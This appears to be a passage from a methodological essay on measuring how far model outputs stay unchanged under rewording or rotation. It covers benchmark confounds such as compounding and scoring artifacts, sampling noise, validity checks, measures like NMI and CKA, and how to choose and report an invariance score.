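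Most of that difference is arithmetic, because any all-or-nothing score falls as tests are added. With six independent items, a model with 86.0% accuracy gets them all right about 40% of the time, and a model with 96.4% accuracy does so about 80% of the time. A gap of about 10 points in accuracy therefore becomes a gap of about 40 points in the all-or-nothing score, even if neither model responds to wording and both make only occasional mistakes.

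Thomas and Thomas tested this by shuffling each model's right and wrong answers among all the items and recalculating the score, 10,000 times. Shuffling keeps the model's accuracy the same but breaks any link between its answers to different wordings of the same theorem. The shuffled scores spanned 40.3 points, more than the 32 points in the real data.

The real scores were also about 9 points higher than the shuffled ones on average, and for six of the eight models in this analysis the difference was too large to be chance. A model that fails one wording of a theorem is more likely than usual to fail another, so its mistakes fall on fewer theorems, leaving more theorems with no mistakes. This could simply be because some theorems are harder than others.

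They also used a measure that ignores whether the answers are right. If p is the share of a theorem's wordings that a model answers correctly, the invariance gap for that theorem is

√(p(1 − p)).

The gap for a theorem is 0 if the model gets all the wordings right or all of them wrong, and reaches its maximum of 0.5 if the model gets half of them right. Across the nine models, the average gap had a correlation of −0.965 with accuracy. Thomas and Thomas slightly overstate this link when they call it algebraically inevitable, because a model that got half the theorems right in every wording and the other half wrong in every wording would have 50% accuracy and a gap of 0. But every model was right on 86% to 96% of items, which leaves little room for the gap to vary independently of accuracy.

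On 100 harder theorems, where accuracy ranged from 38% to 81%, the correlation was −0.415 and could have been due to chance. The two models that reason at length before answering had the smallest gaps on these theorems, although reasoning had made no systematic difference on the easier ones.

### The conditional inconsistency rate

To separate sensitivity to wording from difficulty, Thomas and Thomas look only at theorems that a model answers correctly in the original wording. The conditional inconsistency rate is the share of these theorems for which the model answers at least one rewording incorrectly, excluding rewordings that the audit flagged.

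Models get different theorems right, so the fairest comparison uses the 43 theorems that every model answered correctly in the original wording. On these, the rate ranged from 4.7% (2 theorems) for DeepSeek V3 to 41.9% (18 theorems) for Claude Haiku. In the full set of 103 theorems, 84 met this criterion, and the rates for the same two models were 9.5% and 41.7%. Claude Haiku's disadvantage persists in the full set, but it shrinks from about nine times DeepSeek V3's rate to about four times. The full set includes the original 50 theorems, so it isn't an independent replication.

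The measure does remove one confounder, since a model can't get a high rate just because the original theorems were too hard for it. But the objection about compounding still seems to apply, contrary to what Thomas and Thomas say, because one failure among about six rewordings is enough to count against a theorem. On the 43 shared theorems, accuracy ranged from 87% to 97%. With six independent wordings, those accuracies alone would give rates of 57% and 17%. The 37-point spread is thus largely a 10-point difference in accuracy, amplified by compounding. Reporting the average share of rewordings that fail alongside the conditional rate would make this visible.

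The audit also limits the measure because it removes any rewording that most models fail. A weakness that all models share therefore can't raise any model's rate, so the measure mainly compares models with each other.

The rate also covers only true statements, because all the theorems are true. Thomas and Thomas wrote a false counterpart to each of the 50 theorems, for instance by dropping a condition, and had both versions reworded. At least one rewording changed Claude Haiku's answer for 14.6% of the false statements it had correctly rejected, compared with 39.6% for true statements. For Claude Sonnet the figures were 6.7% and 12.8%. A test with more false statements would have made both models appear less sensitive to rewording.

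### Mistakes in the marking

Everything so far assumes that the tester reads the model's answer correctly. That is easy when the answer is TRUE or FALSE, but often isn't with other kinds of question. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the apparent sensitivity to wording came from how the answers were scored.

Two common shortcuts for scoring a model's answers can fail when a new prompt template changes how the model phrases them. Rigid answer matching searches the model's text for an answer in a fixed format, so it can miss a correct answer in any other format. Log-likelihood scoring compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer options and counts the most probable one as its choice, regardless of what the model would have written.

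Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each benchmark. The templates varied the instructions and the answer format but not the task. The answers were marked twice, once with the usual shortcuts and once with a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, as the judge. The judge received the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, and decided whether the two answers meant the same thing.

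On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under log-likelihood scoring. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points when the judge scored the answers.

The ranking of models also varied less between templates. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, where 1 means that the models rank in the same order under both. The three multiple-choice rows cover the same four models under both methods, and the MATH row covers all seven.

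| Benchmark | Usual marking | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

MATH is the exception because its usual marking already uses algebra software to recognise equivalent answers. This supports the argument because it shows that careful rules work as well as a judge. But 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, still means a lot of reshuffling.

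A judge solves the problem only if it can tell whether two answers mean the same, and this is as much a question of meaning as whether two prompts do. Because the judge is also a language model, its verdict may depend on how an answer is phrased, and a lenient judge would hide real changes. Hua and colleagues first checked their judge against a second one, GPT-4o-mini, which gave nearly the same accuracies on ARC-Challenge. However, Gemini 2.0 Flash's own scores varied by 2.0 points when it judged itself and by 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini judged it. People then marked 600 answers from each benchmark, and their majority verdicts closely matched the judge's.

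This conclusion has limits, because rewording still affected correctness when people marked the answers. Only 73% of the questions were answered correctly under all 12 templates or incorrectly under all 12. For the rest, about a quarter, the choice of template changed whether the answer was correct. On GPQA Diamond, 52% of the questions had consistent results.

Individual results can change while the standard deviation of accuracy stays tiny, because accuracy is a total and changes can cancel. Suppose a model gets only questions 1 to 50 of a 100-question benchmark right with one template, and only questions 51 to 100 right with another. Its accuracy is 50% both times and the standard deviation is 0, but every result has changed. Hua and colleagues show that a benchmark's total is much steadier than people had thought, but a steady total is little evidence that a model is invariant question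 by question.

### Answers that change by chance

A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, and software usually picks a word at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable word. At higher temperatures, the same question can get different answers, so M(x) is no longer a single output and the definition of invariance no longer applies as written. The natural fix is to require each answer to have the same probability under every wording.

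A tester who asks each question once can't estimate those probabilities. Suppose a model answers TRUE 90% of the time to each of two wordings. It treats them alike, but its answers will differ in 18% of trials. A tester who saw only one such trial would wrongly attribute the difference to the wording.

Repeating the same wording gives a baseline. If the model answers TRUE with probability p to one wording and q to the other, then

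disagreement between wordings = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

disagreement within a wording, on average = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q).

Suppose a model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question with probability p under one wording and q under another. The rate at which answers to different wordings disagree, minus the average rate at which repeated answers to the same wording disagree, is (p − q)², which is zero only if the wording doesn't change the probability of "yes". With p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, answers to different wordings disagree 42% of the time. Repeated answers to the same wording disagree 33% of the time on average, so the wording accounts for the other 9 percentage points.

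Thomas and Thomas ran their main tests at temperature 0, where repeating a question changed almost nothing. They then asked for eight answers to each item at temperature 0.7, and called a failure systematic if at most two of the eight were correct. Of the theorems Claude Haiku had answered correctly in the original wording, 37.5% had a failure and 35.4% had a systematic one. For Claude Sonnet, the figures were 12.8% and 10.6%. Chance therefore explains little of the inconsistency in these two models. The test used 50 theorems, too few to separate the models in the middle of the ranking.

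*Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) ran each combination of model and prompt five times on a set of exam questions about project management. Total accuracy had a standard deviation of at most 0.58 percentage points between runs. This suggests that the ranking of the models is stable, but as with templates, individual answers may change much more than the total. For agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* reports that every model solved substantially more tasks in at least one run than in all runs.

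Measured accuracy also depends on which questions happen to be in the test. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, ranked 20 prompts by accuracy on five random draws of questions, using three small models that always chose the most probable word. For Mistral 7B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, a different prompt ranked first in each of five draws of 200 questions. Even when two draws ranked the prompts similarly overall, the top prompt often changed, mostly because the best prompts were nearly equal. If one wording beats another by a point or two on 200 questions, the difference may be due to the choice of questions rather than the wording.

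### Repeats and variants together

The models in *FormInv* and *Flaw or Artifact?* are no longer among the strongest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in 136 families of four. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family has one original and three variants with different wording, objects or layout, and a model passes a family only if it gives 16 correct answers, four to each prompt.

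The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. On the stricter score they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6% of families.

GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right 97.8% of the time and passed 92.4% of families. If its errors were independent, it would have gotten all 16 answers right in only about 70% of families. Its errors must therefore be concentrated in a few families, where it got about 5 of the 16 answers wrong on average.

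However, the score measures more than invariance to rewording. It combines repeated attempts with changes to the prompt, and a variant with different objects can have a different correct answer, so the families aren't paraphrase sets. The score also depends more on vision than on wording. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, 316 of the 544 prompts include an image, and Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to visual perception.

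The percentages also depend on how the prompts were chosen. Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts, so failures should be more common here than on ordinary easy questions. Faisal reports that human raters also made mistakes, averaging 90.8% on a single attempt, which is lower than the best models' score.

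## How can a proxy be checked without a true value, and which one should be chosen?

The people who built early thermometers also had no true value to check their readings against. They marked 0° at the freezing point of water and 100° at the boiling point, and divided the space between into equal steps. Thermometers with different liquids then agreed at 0° and 100° but nowhere in between. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of notes on Hasok Chang's 2004 book of that name, gives these readings:

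| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Finding out which liquid expands evenly with temperature seems to require a thermometer that is already right. In *Inventing Temperature*, Chang asks how scientists solved this circular problem. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains that Henri Victor Regnault, a French experimentalist of the 1840s, made progress without an unquestionable starting point. He required only that thermometers of one type agree with each other when he varied how he built them. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed, while air thermometers agreed much more closely. This was a reason to drop mercury, but it didn't establish that air expands evenly.

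Scores for partial invariance resemble these thermometers. The five scores for classifiers of 2 by 2 images all reach 100% for the same classifiers, but they ranged from 75.0% to 94.7% for a classifier with one inconsistent orbit. More images can't narrow that range, because the tester already had all 16. The range gives a rough idea of the definitional uncertainty, which JCGM describes as the practical minimum uncertainty of any measurement of a quantity. Adding detail to the definition, such as by counting orbits instead of images, changes this uncertainty.

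Lacking a single true value is normal in measurement. *What is measurement uncertainty?* (Mari, Brown and colleagues, 2025) argues that most quantities people measure in daily life have some definitional uncertainty. The paper objects to a 2023 guide's definition of measurement uncertainty as doubt about "the true value", because it only fits quantities with a single true value.

Lord Kelvin eventually gave temperature a better definition by basing it on the theory of heat. Partial invariance has no such theory yet, so testers, like Regnault, can rule out bad measures but can't prove that one is right.

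### Construct validity

Social scientists have long measured things that nobody can observe directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives the example of socioeconomic status, which researchers infer from things they can observe, such as income. The unobservable thing is called a construct, and a measure has construct validity if it captures the construct it is meant to capture.

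A measure can be reliable without being valid, like a bathroom scale that always shows 5 kg too much. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that much of the effort to repair AI benchmarks goes into reliability, which isn't the ultimate goal.

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven parts. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes several of them, and five apply directly to an invariance score:

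- Content validity: the score covers everything relevant. A rotation score based on quarter turns alone leaves out a 10° tilt.
- Convergent validity: the score agrees with other measures of the same thing.
- Discriminant validity: the score doesn't merely follow something else, such as accuracy.
- Predictive validity: the score predicts something observable that ought to depend on invariance.
- Hypothesis validity: the score supports what people already have good reason to believe about invariance.

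AI researchers often skip this work. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites Bean and colleagues, who reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that more than half had a contested definition of what they measured, or none. Slightly under half came with no argument or evidence for their validity. Quiroga and colleagues likewise found no existing method for testing the quality of invariance measures when they published their own in 2023.

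### What each check can rule out

The most informative check is to run a measure on cases where the right answer is already known. It takes the most explaining, so it comes after the other four.

A baseline shows what score a measure gives when there is nothing for it to detect. Suppose a classifier outputs "ship" for 95% of photographs and "barge" for the rest, and its agreement rate under rotation is 91%. A tester can shuffle the pairs, so that each photograph's label is compared with that of a different photograph's rotated copy. The shuffled pairs still agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time, so the 91% is almost entirely due to how often the classifier outputs "ship". Another useful baseline, an untrained network, showed that the softmax measure of Kvinge and colleagues can give a network a good score for hardly responding to its input.

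Beating a baseline shows that the score picks up some relationship between a picture and its rotated copy, but this need not be invariance.

Resampling shows whether a score depends on which pictures the tester happened to draw. Quiroga and colleagues' variance ratio does well on this test. With only 24 pictures and 24 transformations, it was within 10.6% of its value with 2,304 of each. Kvinge and colleagues used 50 pictures for their deviations and found that using more made little difference. If a score changes a lot between samples, the tester needs more data or a different score. But a score can easily be stable without measuring invariance. Similarly, the close agreement among Liao's raters shows that their ratings are consistent, but not that they are valid.

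Comparing a measure with other measures tests its convergent and discriminant validity, as *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) does for 56 AI benchmarks. If two measures of rotation invariance rank the same networks in opposite orders, they can't both be measuring what the tester intends. Kvinge and colleagues got opposite rankings when they replaced Euclidean distance with cosine similarity.

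Agreement between measures is harder to interpret, because two measures can share a fault. In the eighteenth century, the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics preferred other methods, but NYU's notes quote Chang's judgement that each was as poorly established as Wedgwood's. The main strength of these other methods was that they agreed with each other.

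Discriminant validity is also hard to judge, because a score that closely follows accuracy may be measuring only accuracy, or accurate networks may really be more invariant. A tester can separate these possibilities by comparing equally accurate networks. Kvinge and colleagues' two network designs were both highly accurate on rotated digits but had different invariance scores, so those scores reflect something besides accuracy.

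The remaining check is whether the proxy predicts how networks behave on real images. A tester scores several networks using software rotations, then waits for the harbour camera to photograph real ships as they turn, and counts how often each network changes its label. If the higher-scoring networks aren't more consistent, the score is no use for choosing between them. A successful prediction wouldn't prove that the score measures invariance, since accuracy might predict consistency equally well, but that may not matter to someone choosing a network.

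Another check is to test a prediction about training. Quiroga and colleagues did this when they checked that networks trained on wider ranges of rotation got better scores. Schlesinger and colleagues tried a similar check on six tasks. Training on rotated data usually raised their score for the last layer, but not when the task was to add colour to grey pictures. They suggest that colouring relies more on texture than on position. That is plausible, but the score could also be missing something, and the check can't show whether the hypothesis or the measure is at fault.

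### Filters with a known answer

Schlesinger and colleagues' main experiment, published in October 2026, avoids this ambiguity by using two simple image filters for which the right answer follows from mathematics. The Laplacian compares each pixel with its neighbours and treats all four directions alike, so it is equivariant to every quarter turn. Sobel-X, which detects left-to-right changes, is equivariant to a half turn but not to a 90° or 270° turn.

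They ran all 65,536 black-and-white images of 4 by 4 pixels through each filter, with and without turning them. To limit the number of different outputs, they reduced every output pixel to one of two values and added up the values in each quarter of the image. A 90-degree turn only rearranges the four sums, so this step doesn't break the symmetry.

They then asked how well the output for an image determines the output for its turned copy, and vice versa. If a filter is equivariant, each output fixes the other exactly, because a reversible rule connects them. The score is normalised mutual information:

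NMI(X, Y) = 2 I(X; Y) / (H(X) + H(Y)).

The score is 2 × I(X; Y)/(H(X) + H(Y)), where X is the output for a randomly chosen image and Y is the output for its rotated copy. The entropy H is the uncertainty about an output before seeing either one, in bits. The mutual information I(X; Y) is how much seeing one output reduces the uncertainty about the other. If there are four equally likely outputs, each entropy is 2 bits. When X determines Y, the mutual information is also 2 bits and the score is 1. When X only narrows Y down to two equally likely outputs, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the mutual information is 1 bit and the score is 2 × 1/(2 + 2) = 0.5.

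| Rotation | Laplacian | Sobel-X |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1.0000 | 0.1954 |
| 180° | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 270° | 1.0000 | 0.1954 |

The score is right in all six cases. The half turn of Sobel-X is the most impressive, because it reverses the sign of the output. A measure that compared the output with a rotated copy of the original output would report a large error, whereas NMI gives the right answer without anyone specifying the sign change.

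However, mutual information can be high even when the pairs are shuffled. With the simplified outputs, shuffling reduced the Laplacian's mutual information from 7.32 bits to about 0.8. But when Schlesinger and colleagues kept the full outputs, which had 45,707 distinct values, even shuffled pairs had 14.4 bits, more than 90% of the maximum. With no filter, the real and shuffled pairs both had 16 bits, because every image occurs exactly once and so determines its partner under any pairing, even a random one. Real networks output long lists of decimal numbers that almost never repeat, so NMI is useless for them.

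### A version for real networks

For real networks, Schlesinger and colleagues use centred kernel alignment, or CKA, an existing way of comparing representations. It works as follows:

1. Run a batch of pictures through the network and record each one's representation at some layer.
2. Calculate how similar the representations of every two pictures are, by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Put the similarities in a table and subtract the averages of its rows and columns.
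3. Make a second table from the turned copies of the same pictures.
4. Compare the two tables cell by cell.

If K and K′ are the two tables, then

CKA = ⟨K, K′⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖),

where ⟨K, K′⟩ is the sum of the products of matching cells and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared cells. The result is between 0 and 1. If turning the pictures only rotates or reflects the whole cloud of representations, the similarities between pictures don't change, and CKA is 1. A score below 1 therefore proves that the layer isn't equivariant by any rule of that kind. For a 90° turn, CKA was 1.0000 for the Laplacian and about 0.002 for Sobel-X.

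Because CKA is restricted to rotations and reflections, a moderately low score can come from an unusual rule instead of a lack of equivariance. When Schlesinger and colleagues replaced each of the Laplacian's outputs with an arbitrary code, no information was lost and NMI stayed at 1, but CKA fell close to its shuffled baseline. When they squared some of the output's numbers, which many real networks do in some form, CKA was 0.74, still far above the 0.007 for Sobel-X.

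They then compared CKA with the Lie derivative measure on networks that process sets of points, one of which was exactly equivariant to rotation by design. Lower figures mean more equivariance in both columns.

| Network | Lie derivative error | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly equivariant | 0.9999 | 0.0000 |
| Trained on rotated data | 0.3702 | 0.0087 |
| Trained without rotated data | 0.6413 | 0.0425 |
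| Untrained | 0.2518 | 0.4601 |

The Lie derivative error ranks the exactly equivariant network last and the untrained one first. To compute it, the tester must specify how the output should change, usually by assuming that it stays the same or turns as a picture would. The equivariant network's output follows a different rule. We would expect an error close to 1 from an output that turns like the hand of a clock, because a small turn moves the tip of the hand by its length times the angle. The untrained network scores well because it responds to changes in its input over 700 times less strongly than the other networks, so rotation hardly affects its output.

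These are failures to detect equivariance. If the goal is an unchanging output, the high error for the clock hand is correct, since its output does change. The low error for the untrained network is also correct, although it is no reason to use that network.

Other measures also fail to detect some cases of exact equivariance. LieGG, which detects small input changes that leave a network's output unchanged, failed when the output rotated with the input. The SEIS score of Lin and colleagues failed when rotation mixed a layer's channels.

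CKA also failed one of these tests. Schlesinger and colleagues took an equivariant network whose rule they knew, rotated the pictures by about 115°, and shrank the resulting grids by discarding pixels, which causes aliasing. The true error is the distance between the result the network computed and the result its rule required, relative to the size of the required result.

| Treatment | True error | CKA |
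|---|---|---|
| Full resolution | 0.134 | 0.9994 |
| Pixels discarded | 0.217 | 0.9995 |
| Blurred, then pixels discarded | 0.153 | 0.9989 |

Discarding pixels raised the true error by 62%, and blurring first prevented most of that increase. CKA changed only slightly, and in the wrong direction. Its shuffled baseline was about 0.07 or lower, so the high scores weren't meaningless. CKA compares how pictures relate to each other, and small damage to every picture barely changes those relations.

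Another control separates the network's errors from those introduced by the test, since rotating a picture by 45° slightly damages it before it reaches the network. Schlesinger and colleagues computed 1 − CKA on the pictures without a network and got exactly 0 at quarter turns and about 0.0001 at the other angles they tried. The largest errors they had measured for their networks were between 0.04 and 0.51, so damage to the pictures could not explain them.

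### Passing doesn't prove invariance

Schlesinger and colleagues prove that a score of 1 is necessary for equivariance, though for CKA this applies only to rules that rotate or reflect the representations. A score of 1 isn't sufficient, however. A function that gives each of the 65,536 small images its own random serial number has an NMI of 1 for every rotation, because the serial number identifies the image, which determines the turned image and its serial number. The only rule connecting the two numbers is a look-up table with 65,536 entries, which isn't how anyone would want a network to work.

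Even NMI and CKA scores of 1 do not show that a classifier is invariant. For example, a classifier might swap its scores for "ship" and "barge" whenever a photograph turns by 90°. The swap is a fixed, reversible rule, so the classifier is equivariant and both NMI and CKA are 1, as they are for a perfectly invariant classifier. Yet every photograph of a ship or a barge changes its label with each quarter turn. A tester can use NMI and CKA to look for hidden structure, but has to compare the outputs themselves to check for invariance.

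Cases with a known answer are easy to build for invariance too. Averaging a classifier's scores over the four quarter turns of each photograph makes the classifier exactly invariant to those turns, so every measure should give it a perfect result. Effective invariance would fail this test whenever the averaged classifier was less than fully confident. The swapping classifier should get a poor result. A classifier that always outputs "ship" can be used to check whether a measure rewards insensitivity. If it does, the tester must report accuracy alongside the measure.

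For partial invariance, the tester can start from the averaged classifier and add mistakes, for example by changing the label it gives to one rotated copy of each photograph in 1% of the set, then 5%, then 20%, keeping the earlier mistakes each time. The correct score at each step is unknown, but each classifier fails wherever the previous one does and in further cases too, so its score must not be better. A measure that gets this order wrong is unsuitable, but several measures may get it right.

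### Choosing a measure

Several measures will usually survive these checks, and the intended use has to decide between them. It helps to answer five questions before computing anything, since it is tempting afterwards to prefer the measure that makes a favoured network look good:

1. What decision depends on the score?
2. Which aspect will vary, and over what range?
3. What inputs will the network receive?
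4. How much does a rare failure cost?
5. Do the outputs matter, or the representation?

The table answers them for three invented cases.

| | Ship classifier | Reused network | Swimmer detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Which of two networks to install | Which network's early layers to keep for a new task | Whether a ferry may rely on it |
| Aspect and range | Heading, all directions | Rotation, all directions | Roll of the ferry, up to 15° each way |
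| Inputs | The harbour's own overhead photographs | Pictures from the new task | Scenes from the ferry's camera |
| Rare failure | A minute of a clerk's time | Some extra training | Possibly a death |
| What matters | Labels | Representation | Detections |

For the ship classifier, each changed label matters about equally, so an average is appropriate. The tester should compare random pairs of headings, because no orientation of an overhead photograph is naturally the original. Overhead scenes are also usually larger than the network's input, so the tester can rotate the whole scene before cropping to the ship, which avoids empty corners.

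With 1,000 photographs and one random pair of headings for each, an agreement rate of 90% has a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points. Using the same photographs and headings for both networks makes the comparison more precise. Suppose network A alone changes its label on 40 photographs, and network B alone on 20. Their agreement rates differ by only 2 points, but a split this uneven would be unlikely if the networks were equally steady. The office should also compare the networks' accuracy, then check the one it prefers on real photographs of the same ships at different headings, using its own records to match them. If reopening records is the main burden, the office needs all-or-nothing agreement instead, calculated with as many headings per ship as it actually photographs.

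The reused network needs an internal measure, and the latent deviation of Kvinge and colleagues is suitable because it doesn't reward insensitivity. The distance it divides by should be calculated from the new task's pictures. They calculated it this way in their tests on unfamiliar pictures because they had in mind developers who reuse a network without retraining it. The developer should try both Euclidean distance and cosine similarity, and treat the result as undecided if the two rank the candidates differently.

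If the deviation is large but CKA is close to 1, rotation probably rearranges the information without destroying it, and new final layers may be able to learn to compensate. This is less likely if CKA is also low.

The developer can also test each candidate directly by training a simple final layer on unrotated pictures from the new task and counting how often its labels change when the pictures are rotated. Training only the last layer is quick. If it is practical to do this for every candidate, the result is more relevant to the choice than any internal score, which then mainly helps to explain the result.

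For the swimmer detector, an average over all pictures can be dangerous because it can hide how many scenes contain a miss. Suppose a tester tries 3,000 scenes at 31 angles each, and the detector finds the swimmer in 99.9% of the 93,000 pictures. The 93 misses could all come from one kind of scene, or they could be spread over 93 scenes, in which case the detector misses a person at some angle in about 3% of scenes. The tester should therefore count scenes, and pass a scene only if the detector finds the swimmer at every angle. The share of scenes that pass is called robust accuracy. A scene also fails if the detector misses the swimmer at all 31 angles.

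If all 3,000 scenes pass and the tester drew them independently, the 95% upper bound on the share of such scenes with a failure at a tested angle is about 0.1%. One failed scene raises it to about 0.16%. These bounds don't apply to angles between the tested ones, so the tester should use a finer grid around any angle where the detector is nearly fooled and, if the network is small enough, a proof over the whole range. They also don't apply to fog or waves unless the scenes include them. Video from a rolling ferry can help check the software rotations, because a real roll also blurs the picture and moves the horizon. The tester should report false alarms separately, because a detector that always raises the alarm would have no misses.

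### What to report with a score

"The network is 94% invariant to rotation" tells a reader very little. A useful report gives:

- the aspect, its range and the size of the steps, and how the software fills in corners and estimates pixels
- where the inputs came from, how many independent ones there were, and which version of each served as the reference
- the exact formula, including the distance, the weights, the divisor, and whether it takes an average or the worst case
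- for a worst-case score, how the tester searched for the worst case
- any inputs the tester removed and why, such as rewordings that an audit flagged as faulty
- accuracy on the same inputs
- the score for a constant classifier, an untrained network or shuffled pairs, and the results of any tests with a known answer
- the margin of error from sampling, and how much the score varies between networks trained from different random starting weights

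The margin of error covers only the choice of inputs. The tester can also report results from two or three other reasonable formulas to show the uncertainty in the definition. If network A ranks above network B on all of them, the choice of formula hardly matters. If the order changes, readers need to know that before they rely on the ranking.

The most useful thing to publish is the full table of outputs, with one row for each input and one column for each transformation. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for releasing such data for AI tests in general, because without it outsiders find it hard to judge whether a score means what its publisher intends. For invariance, the table also lets readers calculate a different score from the one published. A coastguard that cares about the worst heading can calculate its own score from the harbour office's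 table, but not from the office's average.
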